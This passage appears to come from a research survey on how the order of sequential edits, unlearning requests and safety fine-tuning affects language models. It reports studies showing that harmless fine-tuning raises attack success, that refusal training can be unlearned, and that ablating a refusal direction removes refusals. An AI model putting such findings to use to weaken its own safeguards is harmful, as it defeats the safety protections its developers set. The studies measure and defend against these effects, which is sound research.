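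But the 99% isn't comparable with the 40.5% for FT-M. Xu and colleagues take their success measure from the earlier research that Yang and colleagues criticised, and a test with freely written answers might give much lower scores. An edit can also survive but have little effect on related answers, as Slocum and colleagues found with AlphaEdit.

Drift in the norm and condition number can't be the whole explanation either. A random rotation would also leave both unchanged, but it would scramble everything stored in the matrix. MOSE's success must therefore depend partly on the term with $K_0$, which penalises changes to old values.

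### Long streams of unlearning requests

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of sequential unlearning. They divided 3.3 million tokens of BBC news into four parts and had Llama 2 7B unlearn them one after another, using gradient ascent, NPO and versions of both that try to protect the model's knowledge of articles it was meant to retain. That knowledge tended to fall as the model unlearned each part. They didn't report whether the first part stayed forgotten.

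A low score on the forget set can mislead, even after a single unlearning request. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO both reduced the model's score to zero on questions about the forgotten news, but also on questions about the retained news. Zero was also the wrong target, because a model retrained without the forgotten articles still scored 33 out of 100 on questions about them.

A model can also collapse suddenly between two requests. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 7B forget three groups of invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. After the first request, the model still had 75% accuracy on the authors it was supposed to forget. After the second, its accuracy on the newly targeted authors was only about 18%, but its accuracy on real authors had fallen from 86% to 0%.

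The paper that introduces O³ attributes the loss of earlier patches to interference. If every unlearning request trains the same small set of added weights, a later request can overwrite an earlier one's effect. O³ penalises overlap between the directions that successive requests use in those weights. A separate detector activates the added weights more strongly the more a question resembles something the model should have forgotten. The penalty compares each request only with the one before it, so the third request could still interfere with the first.

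Some later tests don't check whether earlier removals last. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, removed TOFU's fictional authors a tenth at a time, in nine consecutive rounds. Gradient ascent collapsed immediately, and NPO got steadily worse. Their own method, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself with blurred attention, kept an average score for forgetting and usefulness close to 75 out of 100. But they measured forgetting only on the newest group, so the score could have stayed high even if the first group's details had returned.

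### Three hundred requests

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, tested much longer streams. They had GPT-4o invent 600 pieces of personal, copyright-related and harmful text, trained models on them, and then sent up to 300 unlearning requests. For comparison, they trained a reference model without the forget set. If $F$ measures how well a model reproduces the answers in the forget set, and $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the same measure for the reference, the forget score is

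$$\max\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{ref}}}-1\right|\right)$$

A perfect match scores 1. A collapsed model has $F=0$ and scores 0, so collapse doesn't count as success. A model that has unlearned far too little also scores 0. The retain score works the same way on the retain set. The table lists the forget score first.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, 60 requests | Llama 3 8B, 300 requests | Qwen3 14B, 60 requests | Qwen3 14B, 300 requests |
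|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.40 |
| NPO with a penalty for changes on retained data | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
| O³ | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.78 |

Gradient ascent destroyed both models. Llama's accuracy on school maths problems fell to 0%, compared with 59% for the reference model. NPO did narrower damage. After 300 requests, Llama's retain score under NPO was only 0.09, but the model still solved 51% of the maths problems. A general benchmark would therefore have missed most of the harm to material that resembled the forget set.

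FIT has a safeguard for each of three suspected causes of failure:

- *Overlapping requests.* If many requests contain the same common words, unlearning pushes down the probability of those words again and again. FIT skips passages that resemble earlier requests, unless leaving them out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. The exception matters for pairs like "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", which look alike but contain different private facts.
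- *Unstable steps.* FIT estimates how strongly the model depends on the text in each request. It uses a harsh unlearning method where the dependence is weak and a gentle one where it is strong.
- *Weight drift.* FIT switches off each layer in turn to see how much the loss changes, then updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most for the request.

Xu and colleagues removed one safeguard at a time and repeated the 300 requests on Llama. Without the choice of method, the scores fell from 0.73 and 0.71 to 0.14 and 0.07. Without the choice of layers, they fell to 0.40 and 0.48. Removing the filter for overlapping requests had the smallest effect, lowering the scores to 0.66 and 0.63. In this test, the size and placement of the updates mattered more than repeated content. Real users might send many more near-duplicates than GPT-4o generated, which would make the filter more useful.

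The scores don't always fall steadily. In Qwen, FIT's forget score dropped from 0.89 after 60 requests to 0.75 after 120, then returned to 0.89 by the end. The forget score covers the whole forget set, so it doesn't show whether the earliest requests scored worse than the latest.

### Lost or only hidden?

Researchers can use *relearning* to test whether a patch has removed content or only suppressed it. They briefly train the patched model further and see how much of its old performance returns. A quick recovery suggests that the patch had mostly suppressed the content.

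Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used this measure after single requests and after streams of 6 to 100. They call forgetting *reversible* if performance returns to about its original level, and *irreversible* if it stays low. The table shows accuracy for Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model trained to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. The random-label method trains the model on random tokens instead of the real ones.

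| Method and step size | Requests | Data | Before | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 1 | Forget set | 78.9% | 60.3% | 76.9% |
| | | Retain set | 65.5% | 50.9% | 65.5% |
| Random labels, 0.000005 | 100 | Forget set | 78.9% | 0.1% | 80.8% |
| | | Retain set | 65.5% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| Random labels, 0.00003 | 100 | Forget set | 78.9% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
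| | | Retain set | 65.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

After 100 requests, the two random-label models looked equally damaged, with almost no correct answers on either set. But one recovered completely and the other hardly at all. Their treatment differed only in step size, by a factor of six.

The number of requests can have the same effect. Qwen2.5 7B originally solved 80% of a set of school maths problems, and gradient ascent on mathematical text reduced this to 0% after either 6 or 100 requests. Relearning restored the score to 78% in the model that had received 6 requests but left it at 0% in the model that had received 100, with the same step size.

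The model's internal activations help explain this. Unlearning had changed their overall structure very little where performance recovered. Xu and colleagues argue that small weight changes near the output layer are enough to ruin a model's answers while its earlier layers still represent the content, much as Samanta and colleagues found in their tiny networks. The activations had changed much more, and in many layers, where performance didn't recover.

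Relearning is an imperfect measure of what a model still knew. One model in the table reached 80.8% accuracy on the forget set, above its original 78.9%, so the extra training must have taught it something as well as restoring what it knew. Recovery after training on unrelated data is stronger evidence that the content was still there, and Xu and colleagues report that this also happens.

A developer wants the model to permanently lose the material in the forget set and nothing else. None of the runs with 100 requests on Yi-6B achieved this. Either the forgotten material came back, or the model also stayed worse on the retained material. The cases where it came back are especially worrying for earlier patches, because every later patch means more training.

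### Relapse after new learning

Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, observed such a return in image classifiers. They split the 200 classes of TinyImageNet into 20 tasks of ten. They trained a network to learn and unlearn these tasks in a long mixed sequence, and tracked its accuracy on one of them, Task 0. To limit ordinary forgetting, they kept training the network on a few stored examples of each task it was meant to retain.

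When the network unlearned Task 3, accuracy on Task 0 dropped sharply with every unlearning method tested, long before any request to unlearn Task 0 itself. Accuracy partly recovered during the next learning step, when the network trained on its stored examples, and fell again with later unlearning requests.

Three of the methods had already reduced accuracy on Task 0 to 10%, the score for guessing among ten classes, before the request to unlearn it arrived. A test of that request alone would have rated them fully successful, even though earlier requests had caused the drop. Two other methods, SalUn and JiT, hardly reduced accuracy on Task 0 at all.

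After the request, Adhikari and colleagues deleted the stored examples of Task 0. When the network later learned several new tasks, accuracy on Task 0 rose again with every method except one that had already collapsed. The researchers call this *relapse* and attribute it to similarity between the old and new classes, since learning to recognise new classes can rebuild features that also help with the old ones.

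This differs from what Schessl saw in language models, where a deleted answer became somewhat more probable after further deletions. In the image classifiers, the trigger was learning new material that the network had not been asked to forget. A developer who adds a harmless skill to a chatbot might therefore revive something that an earlier patch removed. However, an experiment on small image networks can't show how often this would happen in a language model.

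### Why a single order can't settle commutativity

None of these researchers ran the same patches in a different order, so their results don't show whether the order matters. An early patch that fails after a later one is added might fail in either order, as the dose guard did in the toy chatbot. If the patches were pure projections, losing the early one would show that order matters, but fine-tuning and most model edits aren't projections.

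Even if all the patches survive, their order might still matter. MOSE preserved almost all of 4,000 factual edits, but it works by rotation, and the result of combining rotations in three or more dimensions generally depends on their order. If you tip a book forwards and then spin it to the right, each by a quarter-turn, it ends up facing a different way than if you spin it first. MOSE also fits each rotation to a matrix that earlier edits have changed. Making the same edits in a different order could therefore give different weights, and perhaps different answers to untested questions.

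Different patch orders are even harder to compare when the model collapses. If gradient ascent reduces the model to gibberish in every order, all the orders will score zero, and the sequence will appear not to matter.

When patches are applied in only one order, each patch's position is tied to its content. The first batch of 20 edits in Llama 3 may have faded because it came first, or because those 20 facts were unusually fragile. The researchers could separate these explanations by running the five batches five times, with a different batch first each time. If whichever batch came first always faded most, position would be the likely cause. To see whether the order had changed anything else, they could then compare the five finished models on all 100 edits and on unrelated questions, using several random seeds for any step that involves chance.

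## Does it matter where safety training falls among other training?

A company may train its health chatbot to read lab reports or answer in German, as well as to refuse certain requests. It has to decide whether to teach the refusals before or after the other skills. A company that starts with a published chat model often has no choice, because the model's maker has already done the safety training.

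### Safety training first or last

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on nine pairs of tasks, each with one safety task and one ordinary task, in both orders. The three safety tasks were spotting toxic statements about social groups, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well when someone objects to an offensive remark. The three ordinary tasks were school science and two sets of common-sense questions. They ran each experiment with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy at the end of training for four of the pairs.

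| Pair | Safety task, trained first | Safety task, trained last | Ordinary task, trained last | Ordinary task, trained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and science | 54.6% | 97.7% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| Stereotypes and common sense (first set) | 51.2% | 97.8% | 71.3% | 53.4% |
| Toxic statements and common sense (first set) | 87.2% | 90.4% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| Toxic statements and common sense (second set) | 53.1% | 91.0% | 60.6% | 51.8% |

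In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the safety task when it learned safety first than it forgot of the ordinary task when it learned the ordinary task first. The average losses were 17.9 and 3.8 percentage points, respectively. Training on safety last therefore usually gave the better compromise, but in the second row it lowered the score on the common-sense questions by 18 points.

These are mostly quiz scores, and a model can do worse on a quiz without becoming more willing to help with something harmful. Some of the drop may come from the format of the questions. The answers in the second common-sense set are "yes" or "no", and after training on it the model scored close to chance on the toxic statements, which also have two possible answers.

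Ung and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the curvature of the loss. After training on the first task, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, so if later training moves the weights by $d$, that loss rises by about $\frac12 d^{\top}Hd$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The same movement therefore raises the loss more where the curvature is high. They found higher curvature after training on stereotypes and toxic statements than after the ordinary tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though there were only six tasks. The third safety task had low curvature and the model forgot little of it, which suggests that safety training isn't easily forgotten just because it concerns safety.

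The losses also differed between social groups. After each of the three ordinary tasks, accuracy on toxic statements fell most for statements about Muslims. In the worst case, one group's loss was about 10 points greater than the average.

A third round of training on a random 5% of the original safety data, around 110 examples, nearly restored the original scores. A developer who can't do the safety training last can therefore repeat a little of it afterwards.

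### Three harmless tasks in six orders

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested longer sequences on two chat models that already had safety training, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned each model on three harmless tasks, with 5,000 examples per task: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They then measured attack success on 240 harmful requests, using another model as the judge.

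| Order of training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of the tasks | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

Every order left both models answering more harmful requests than before, but the increase varied widely, from 14 to 46 points in Llama. The worst results came when the models trained on science last. Science isn't especially harmful in itself, since attack success rose only from 5.8% to 10.4% when Llama trained on it first.

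Training on code raised Llama's attack success from 5.8% to 30.4% when it was the first task, but lowered attack success in both models when it was the last, regardless of the order of the other two tasks. That drop doesn't necessarily mean the models regained their refusals, because the measure counts only answers that the judge finds harmful. A model that responded to a harmful request with irrelevant code would also score as safe.

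Chance probably explains only a small part of the differences. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the first order in the table with three seeds, and the standard deviation was 2.5 points for Llama and 1.3 for Mistral. With a second seed for Mistral, science was still the worst task to put last and code the best, though the gap between their averages shrank from 13 points to 8.

### What replay preserves

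*Replay* means mixing examples from earlier training into later training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to each of the three tasks. Of these, 350 were harmful requests answered with a refusal, and 150 were harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered helpfully.

They used the examples in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the stored responses. The second, a form of *distillation*, trained the model to reproduce the original chat model's scores for each possible next token. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Unforgotten Safety* that this kind of distillation preserved safety better than the other methods they tried, but they tested it after only one task.

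The next table gives averages over three of the six orders. The over-refusal rates come from a deliberately hard set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests.

| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks without replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
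| Replay of stored responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Fine-tuning on the stored responses made Mistral refuse almost every harmful request, including many that the original model would have answered, but also two-thirds of the hard harmless ones. Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour. That is good if the original model behaved well, but Mistral didn't, and Llama already refused far too many harmless requests.

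Without replay, some of the caution Llama lost was excessive. Its over-refusal fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, so training on the harmless tasks had made it less likely to refuse in general.

On an easier set of harmless requests, Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with the stored responses and to 10.5% with both stored responses and distillation, but was 4.5% with distillation alone. Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so a developer looking only at those scores wouldn't have noticed the increase. In two training orders with Mistral, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in the mixture of examples lowered over-refusal on the hard set by 11 and 15 points, while attack success rose by about 6 points and 1 point.

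Replay also made attack success depend much less on order. With both kinds of training on the stored examples, the attack success rate ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% across the six orders in Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% in Llama, though rates this low have little room to vary. Order still affected how often the models refused harmless requests, with over-refusal on the hard set ranging from 56% to 68% in Mistral and from 67% to 77% in Llama.

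Replay may protect less in other settings. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, then law, then code. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 out of 100 without replay, and to 64.8 when safety examples made up 10% of each round's data. The score averages refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias, so it isn't comparable with attack success.

### Why the same unlearning can drive two models apart

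In the experiments so far, models trained in different orders already behaved differently. Yu and colleagues studied what happens when a developer then applies the same unlearning procedure to models trained on the same data in different orders. They began with a linear model, for which they could prove what happens.

The model trains on dataset A and then dataset B, or the reverse. At each stage it minimises its squared error plus a penalty for moving away from its previous weights. The penalty makes the final weights depend on the order, except in special cases such as when every input in A is perpendicular to every input in B.

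The developer then runs gradient ascent on a forget set of $k$ examples. Put their inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and their answers in $y$. With step size $\eta$, each step changes the weights $w$ to

$$w+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}(Xw-y)$$

Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ steps. If we subtract one model's update from the other's, $y$ cancels, which leaves

$$d_t=(I+M)^t\,d_0,\qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X$$

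The initial difference $d_0$ is the sum of two parts. One part, $p$, is a linear combination of the forget inputs, and the other is perpendicular to all of them. Multiplying the perpendicular part by $M$ gives zero, so that part never changes. But each step stretches $p$, so $p$ grows exponentially.

For example, suppose there is one forget input, $(1,0)$, and each step increases differences between models along it by 10%. If two models start out differing by $(0.01,\,0.5)$, the small first component grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps and 138 after 100, while the second stays at 0.5.

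Yu and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs is at least

$$\frac{\sigma^2\lVert p\rVert^2}{4m}(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average stretch per step, weighted by how much of $p$ lies in each direction, and $\sigma$ is positive if the test inputs can detect every change within the span. The paper also proves that $p$ is almost never exactly zero when the data come from continuous distributions. Eventually the two models are so far apart that they can't both be close to the same model retrained without the forget set.

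The exponential growth depends on gradient ascent. Each model's own error on the forget set grows by the same factors, so both models are useless by the time the gap between them is very large. A patch that trains towards fixed answers, such as refusal fine-tuning, uses gradient descent, which replaces $I+M$ with $I-M$. If the steps are small, the part of the models' difference in the span of the patch's examples shrinks, while the perpendicular part doesn't change. Two linear models would therefore come to agree on the patch's examples but keep their other differences, which a test using only those examples would miss.

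Retraining on the remaining data in a different order might give a different model, so there may be no single retrained model to aim for. The experiments with language models avoid this problem.

### Safety data in four positions

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of each of five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Every copy trained on the same four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school maths, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three stayed in the same order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. Removing the refusals therefore has the same target for all four copies of a model, which is that model retrained on only the other three datasets.

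They then ran one pass of unlearning on the refusal data, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. They wanted to measure how much training history matters, and chose refusals because safety training is a realistic separate stage. They weren't proposing a way to remove refusals, and they didn't release the models.

The forget score is the fall in the average log probability of a standard refusal and 20 rewordings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting. These are the scores with NPO:

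| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.93 | 0.66 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.18 | 2.21 | 3.45 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.76 | 4.00 | 3.07 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.02 | 2.31 | −0.86 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the model forgot least when it learned the refusals last, which Yu and colleagues call the *recency effect*. In the largest Qwen model, the refusals even became more likely. They mention one exception, Qwen2.5 1.5B with SimNPO, but their scores contain another, Qwen2.5 14B with the same method, which forgot less when it learned the refusals first or second than when it learned them last.

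The other three positions show no consistent pattern. The largest Qwen model forgot far more when the refusals were trained third than when they were trained first, while the smallest Llama model did the opposite. A developer who knew only that the refusals weren't trained last couldn't have predicted how quickly the model would forget them.

Part of the recency effect may arise because a model that has just trained on refusals likely assigns them high probability, and gradient ascent pushes only weakly on answers the model is nearly certain of. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models with nearly identical predictions before unlearning still diverged. Leftover optimizer state can't explain it either, since Yu and colleagues reset the optimizer before each stage of fine-tuning.

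The damage to other abilities also varied. With gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on school maths differed by 24 points between positions in Llama 2 13B and by 28 points in Qwen2.5 14B. Some of the gaps in the smallest Qwen model were larger. Slower forgetting often came with less damage, so some of these models may have been at an earlier stage of the same process. But with a larger step size, the copy of Qwen2.5 1.5B that had learned the refusals last was the slowest to forget them and also lost the most other knowledge.

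Most of these results come from one run each, because training all the models was expensive. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds only for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The uncertainty was small in the first few steps and grew as unlearning continued, so the early differences between positions are more reliable than the exact final scores. The recency effect also appeared with a different step-size schedule in the same model. In the Llama model they checked, it appeared only at larger step sizes.

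### How deeply a model forgets

The order of earlier training also affected *what* a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues wrote 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded openings of a compliant answer. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the three kinds of response in each of the six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to make it forget one of the two compliant wordings.

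In four of the orders, only the targeted wording became less likely, and the model could still have complied in other words. In the other two, the only ones in which the model had learned the targeted wording first, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. If the two orders showing this deeper forgetting had been random, the probability of getting exactly those two would have been 1 in 15, so the pattern is suggestive but needs repeating.

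The same patch could remove an unwanted answer from one chatbot but only the answer's most familiar phrasing from another, depending on how each was trained before anyone planned the patch. For a developer, this difference matters more than the speed of forgetting.

### Which methods the result covers

The theorem and experiments concern *local* unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that also use the data to be kept, methods that change the original training to make later unlearning easier, and certified methods that assume more access to the model or data. They conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, ignoring the model's history, and matching retraining.

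Order can still matter when a method uses retained data, as Wang and colleagues found with NegGrad+. They varied the order of later deletions, whereas Yu and colleagues varied the order of the original training and then made a single deletion. The theorem therefore shows only that if two orders of patching leave even a small difference in the weights, a later patch can make it much larger. It doesn't prove that changing the order of two patches produces a difference.

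### Alike today, different after the next patch

Two language models can behave alike now but respond differently to the same next patch, like the chatbots patched by lexicographic revision in opposite orders.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two versions of Llama 3 8B that had similar attack success rates but lost very different shares of their refusals when the refusal direction was removed from their activations. The versions differed in training method, not in training order. Attack success was 1.2% after replay of stored responses and 1.4% after replay combined with distillation. Removing the refusal direction eliminated only 6% of refusals in the first model, compared with 54% in the second. The first model may have come to rely on other directions, or on layers other than the one examined.

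The timing of safety training can matter even during pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of text. They began adding safety material, such as refusals and explanations of why some content is harmful, at the start or after 20% or 60% of the training. Timing made the clearest difference after the models had gone through a later round of harmless training on maths. When the models then generated text in the usual way, those that had begun receiving safety material after about 20% of pretraining were the safest.

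An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone can't explain the result, because the models that received the most safety material weren't the safest. The best timing also depended on how the models generated their answers. With a method that discards continuations the model itself predicts are harmful, starting at the beginning worked best.

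A company choosing between two versions of its chatbot could look for such hidden differences by putting a copy of each through the same small, harmless round of training and testing both again. If only one starts giving doses, the company has found a difference that its original tests couldn't detect.

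## Which methods make order irrelevant, and what do they cost?

A company wouldn't need to compare patch orders if its method always gave the same model for the same set of patches. Such a method has to keep more than the current model, which, as the example of the two museum visitors showed, may not contain enough information to work out the result of a joint removal. The methods below also store something else, such as the original weights and a running total, a separate copy of each patch, a list of rules, or the training data.

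### Sequential edits that match a joint edit

MEMIT, one of the standard model editors, can make many edits at once. In the layer it changes, edit $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a wanted value $v_i$. If $W_0$ is the original weight matrix and the columns of $K_0$ are the old keys to protect, MEMIT chooses the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1\sum_i\lVert(W_0+\Delta)k_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert\Delta K_0\rVert^2$$

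The first term measures how far the edits are from their wanted values, and the second measures the disturbance to old knowledge. Let $r_i=v_i-W_0k_i$ be the error that the original layer makes on edit $i$. The solution is $\Delta=BA^{-1}$, where

$$A=\lambda_2K_0K_0^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_ik_ik_i^{\top},\qquad B=\lambda_1\sum_ir_ik_i^{\top}$$

Each edit adds one term to $A$ and one to $B$. A sum is the same in any order, so the joint solution doesn't depend on the order of the edits.

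Order matters when an editor handles the edits one at a time and leaves out part of this calculation. Suppose a layer has two weights, both starting at 0, and outputs $w\cdot k$. Edit A has the key $(1,0)$, edit B has the key $(1,1)$, and both have a target output of 6. To represent old knowledge, the objective adds the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The joint solution is $(3.6,\,1.2)$, and the table gives the final weights for three sequential editors.

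| Editor | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | $(4,\,1)$ | $(4,\,2)$ |
| Protects earlier keys | $(4.2,\,2.4)$ | $(4.4,\,0.8)$ |
| Protects earlier keys and corrects the error | $(3.6,\,1.2)$ | $(3.6,\,1.2)$ |

The editor in the top row measures each error on the current weights, but protects only the old knowledge, not the edit it has just made. The editor in the middle row includes the earlier keys in $A$, but uses the original layer's error. After edit A, the weights are $(3,0)$ and already output 3 on B's key, so the remaining error is 3. The editor still corrects for 6 and overshoots.

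Liu and colleagues prove that fixing both faults recovers the joint solution at every step. Their update can be written as

$$W_{j+1}=W_j+\lambda_1\,(v_{j+1}-W_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

where $A_{j+1}$ includes the keys of all the edits so far. The proof is short. Let $\Delta_j$ be the total change after $j$ edits, so that $B_j=\Delta_jA_j$. The next edit adds $\lambda_1r_{j+1}k_{j+1}^{\top}$ to $B_j$ and $\lambda_1k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^{\top}$ to $A_j$. Substituting these into $\Delta_{j+1}=B_{j+1}A_{j+1}^{-1}$ gives

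$$\Delta_{j+1}=\Delta_j+\lambda_1(r_{j+1}-\Delta_jk_{j+1})k_{j+1}^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The subtracted term $\Delta_jk_{j+1}$ is what the earlier edits have already contributed to the new one.

The correction also limits how far the weights drift. Suppose a layer has one weight, the penalty for disturbing old knowledge has strength 1, and the same edit is repeated with key 1 and original error $r$. An editor that doesn't protect earlier keys or correct the error adds $r/2$ every time. An editor that protects earlier keys but doesn't correct the error adds $r/2$, then $r/3$, then $r/4$, so its total also grows without limit, but slowly. With the correction, the total change after $t$ edits is $rt/(t+1)$, which never exceeds $r$. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits for the first editor and to its logarithm for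 the second, but stay within a fixed bound for the third. The proof assumes that keys and errors stay below a fixed size and that the keys point in enough different directions.

### Ten thousand edits

Liu and colleagues tested sequences of 10,000 factual edits. On Llama 3 8B, two standard sequential editors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, had failed after about 2,000 edits: the edits no longer worked reliably, and the model had become much less accurate at classifying the sentiment of a sentence. Batch editing still worked at 10,000. Xu, Ma and colleagues had found that AlphaEdit performed much better than this after 4,000 edits on the same model, so the number of edits a method can handle depends on the setup. Liu and colleagues made their sequential edits strictly one at a time, which they describe as the hardest setting.

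The batch-equivalent editor closed most of the gap. On Qwen3-8B, 98.8% of edits from the CounterFact dataset worked after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. An edit counted as working if the wanted answer was the model's most probable one, an easier test than having the model write its answer freely. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to only 49% of reworded prompts from CounterFact, but to 84.5% of those from a second dataset, ZsRE.

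Exact equivalence holds for exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. Liu and colleagues compared three ways to run the same method on Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Edits that worked after 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Joint batch edit, for comparison | 91.3% |
| Keeps running sums and recomputes the change from the original weights | 91.3% |
| Recomputes $A^{-1}$, but updates the weights from the previous step | 88.2% |
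| Updates both $A^{-1}$ and the weights from the previous step | 81.2% |

Rounding errors accumulate in the last two versions, and would accumulate differently in another order, so these versions are only approximately order-independent. The last one is the fastest, completing 10,000 edits on Llama 3 8B in about 9 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. Much of the time saved comes from skipping the large matrix inversion that existing editors perform for every edit, which takes them about 3 seconds across the five edited layers. A developer who wants results that match the batch edit has to accept those 3 seconds per edit.

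The storage requirements are small. Each edited layer of Llama 3 8B needs about 0.8 GB for the key matrix, which existing editors also store, and 0.2 GB for a copy of the original weights. These figures stay the same regardless of the number of edits.

### When the equivalence fails

The guarantee holds only if the editor computes every key and every wanted value on the original model, which it can do by keeping a copy of the original weights. Keys and values computed on an already edited model depend on the earlier edits, and so does the result.

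The proof covers only a single layer, or several layers whose edits are calculated independently. Changing layer 4, for example, alters the activations that reach layer 5, so the keys stored for layer 5 no longer match the ones the model produces. MEMIT usually calculates each layer's edit after changing the layers below it, so the equivalence is only approximate. On Qwen3-8B, with wanted values from the original model, 89.7% of CounterFact edits worked after 10,000 had been made, compared with 92.1% for the batch edit.

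Computing the wanted values on the current model raised this to 93.8%. It also raised success on ZsRE from 88.8% to 98.3%, above the batch edit's 91.3%. But it makes each edit depend on the earlier ones again, so a developer may have to choose between better edits and independence from order.

Order-independence can be a drawback when facts change. Suppose the company edits a maximum dose into the model and later edits in a lower one. If both edits have the same key and equal weight, the joint solution moves the output toward the average of their two target values rather than toward the newer value. To replace the old dose, the engineers would have to subtract its terms from $A$ and $B$, which they can do only if they stored its key and error.

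### Recursive least squares

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, use nearly the same recursion in an editor called RLSEdit. The name refers to recursive least squares, an established method for updating a least-squares solution as new data arrive. Their objective adds up the squared errors on all edits so far, plus a penalty for disturbing old knowledge and another for moving away from the original weights:

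$$\sum_i\lVert W k_i-v_i\rVert^2+\mu^2\lVert WK_0-V_0\rVert^2+\lambda^2\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$$

Here $V_0$ contains the old keys' original values. All the penalties are soft, so the editor can give up a little accuracy on one edit to reduce damage elsewhere. Making $\mu$ extremely large would turn the protection of old knowledge into a hard constraint.

The recursion gives the exact joint minimum for whatever keys and values it receives. As with Liu and colleagues' editor, the order of edits is irrelevant only if those keys and values don't depend on earlier edits.

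After 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, RLSEdit's success rate on Llama 3 8B was 89.9%, compared with 66.8% for AlphaEdit. On Qwen2.5 7B the two were almost level, at 94.5% and 94.1%, and AlphaEdit did slightly better on reworded prompts and at leaving related facts alone. RLSEdit computed its updates 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, but it needs some tuning because the best penalties vary between models. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original weights lowered Llama's success rate to 87%, but Qwen did best without it.

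The results for early edits are less reassuring. When Wang and colleagues retested Llama after all 10,000 edits, the score was 71% for the first 500 edits and 81% for the first 4,000, so the first 500 must have scored about 11 points below the next 3,500. The objective gives every edit equal weight, so position alone shouldn't produce this gap. Those 500 facts may have been harder to edit, or later edits may have changed the activations so that the early keys no longer matched. Shuffling the edits would help separate these explanations.

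### Merging separate patches

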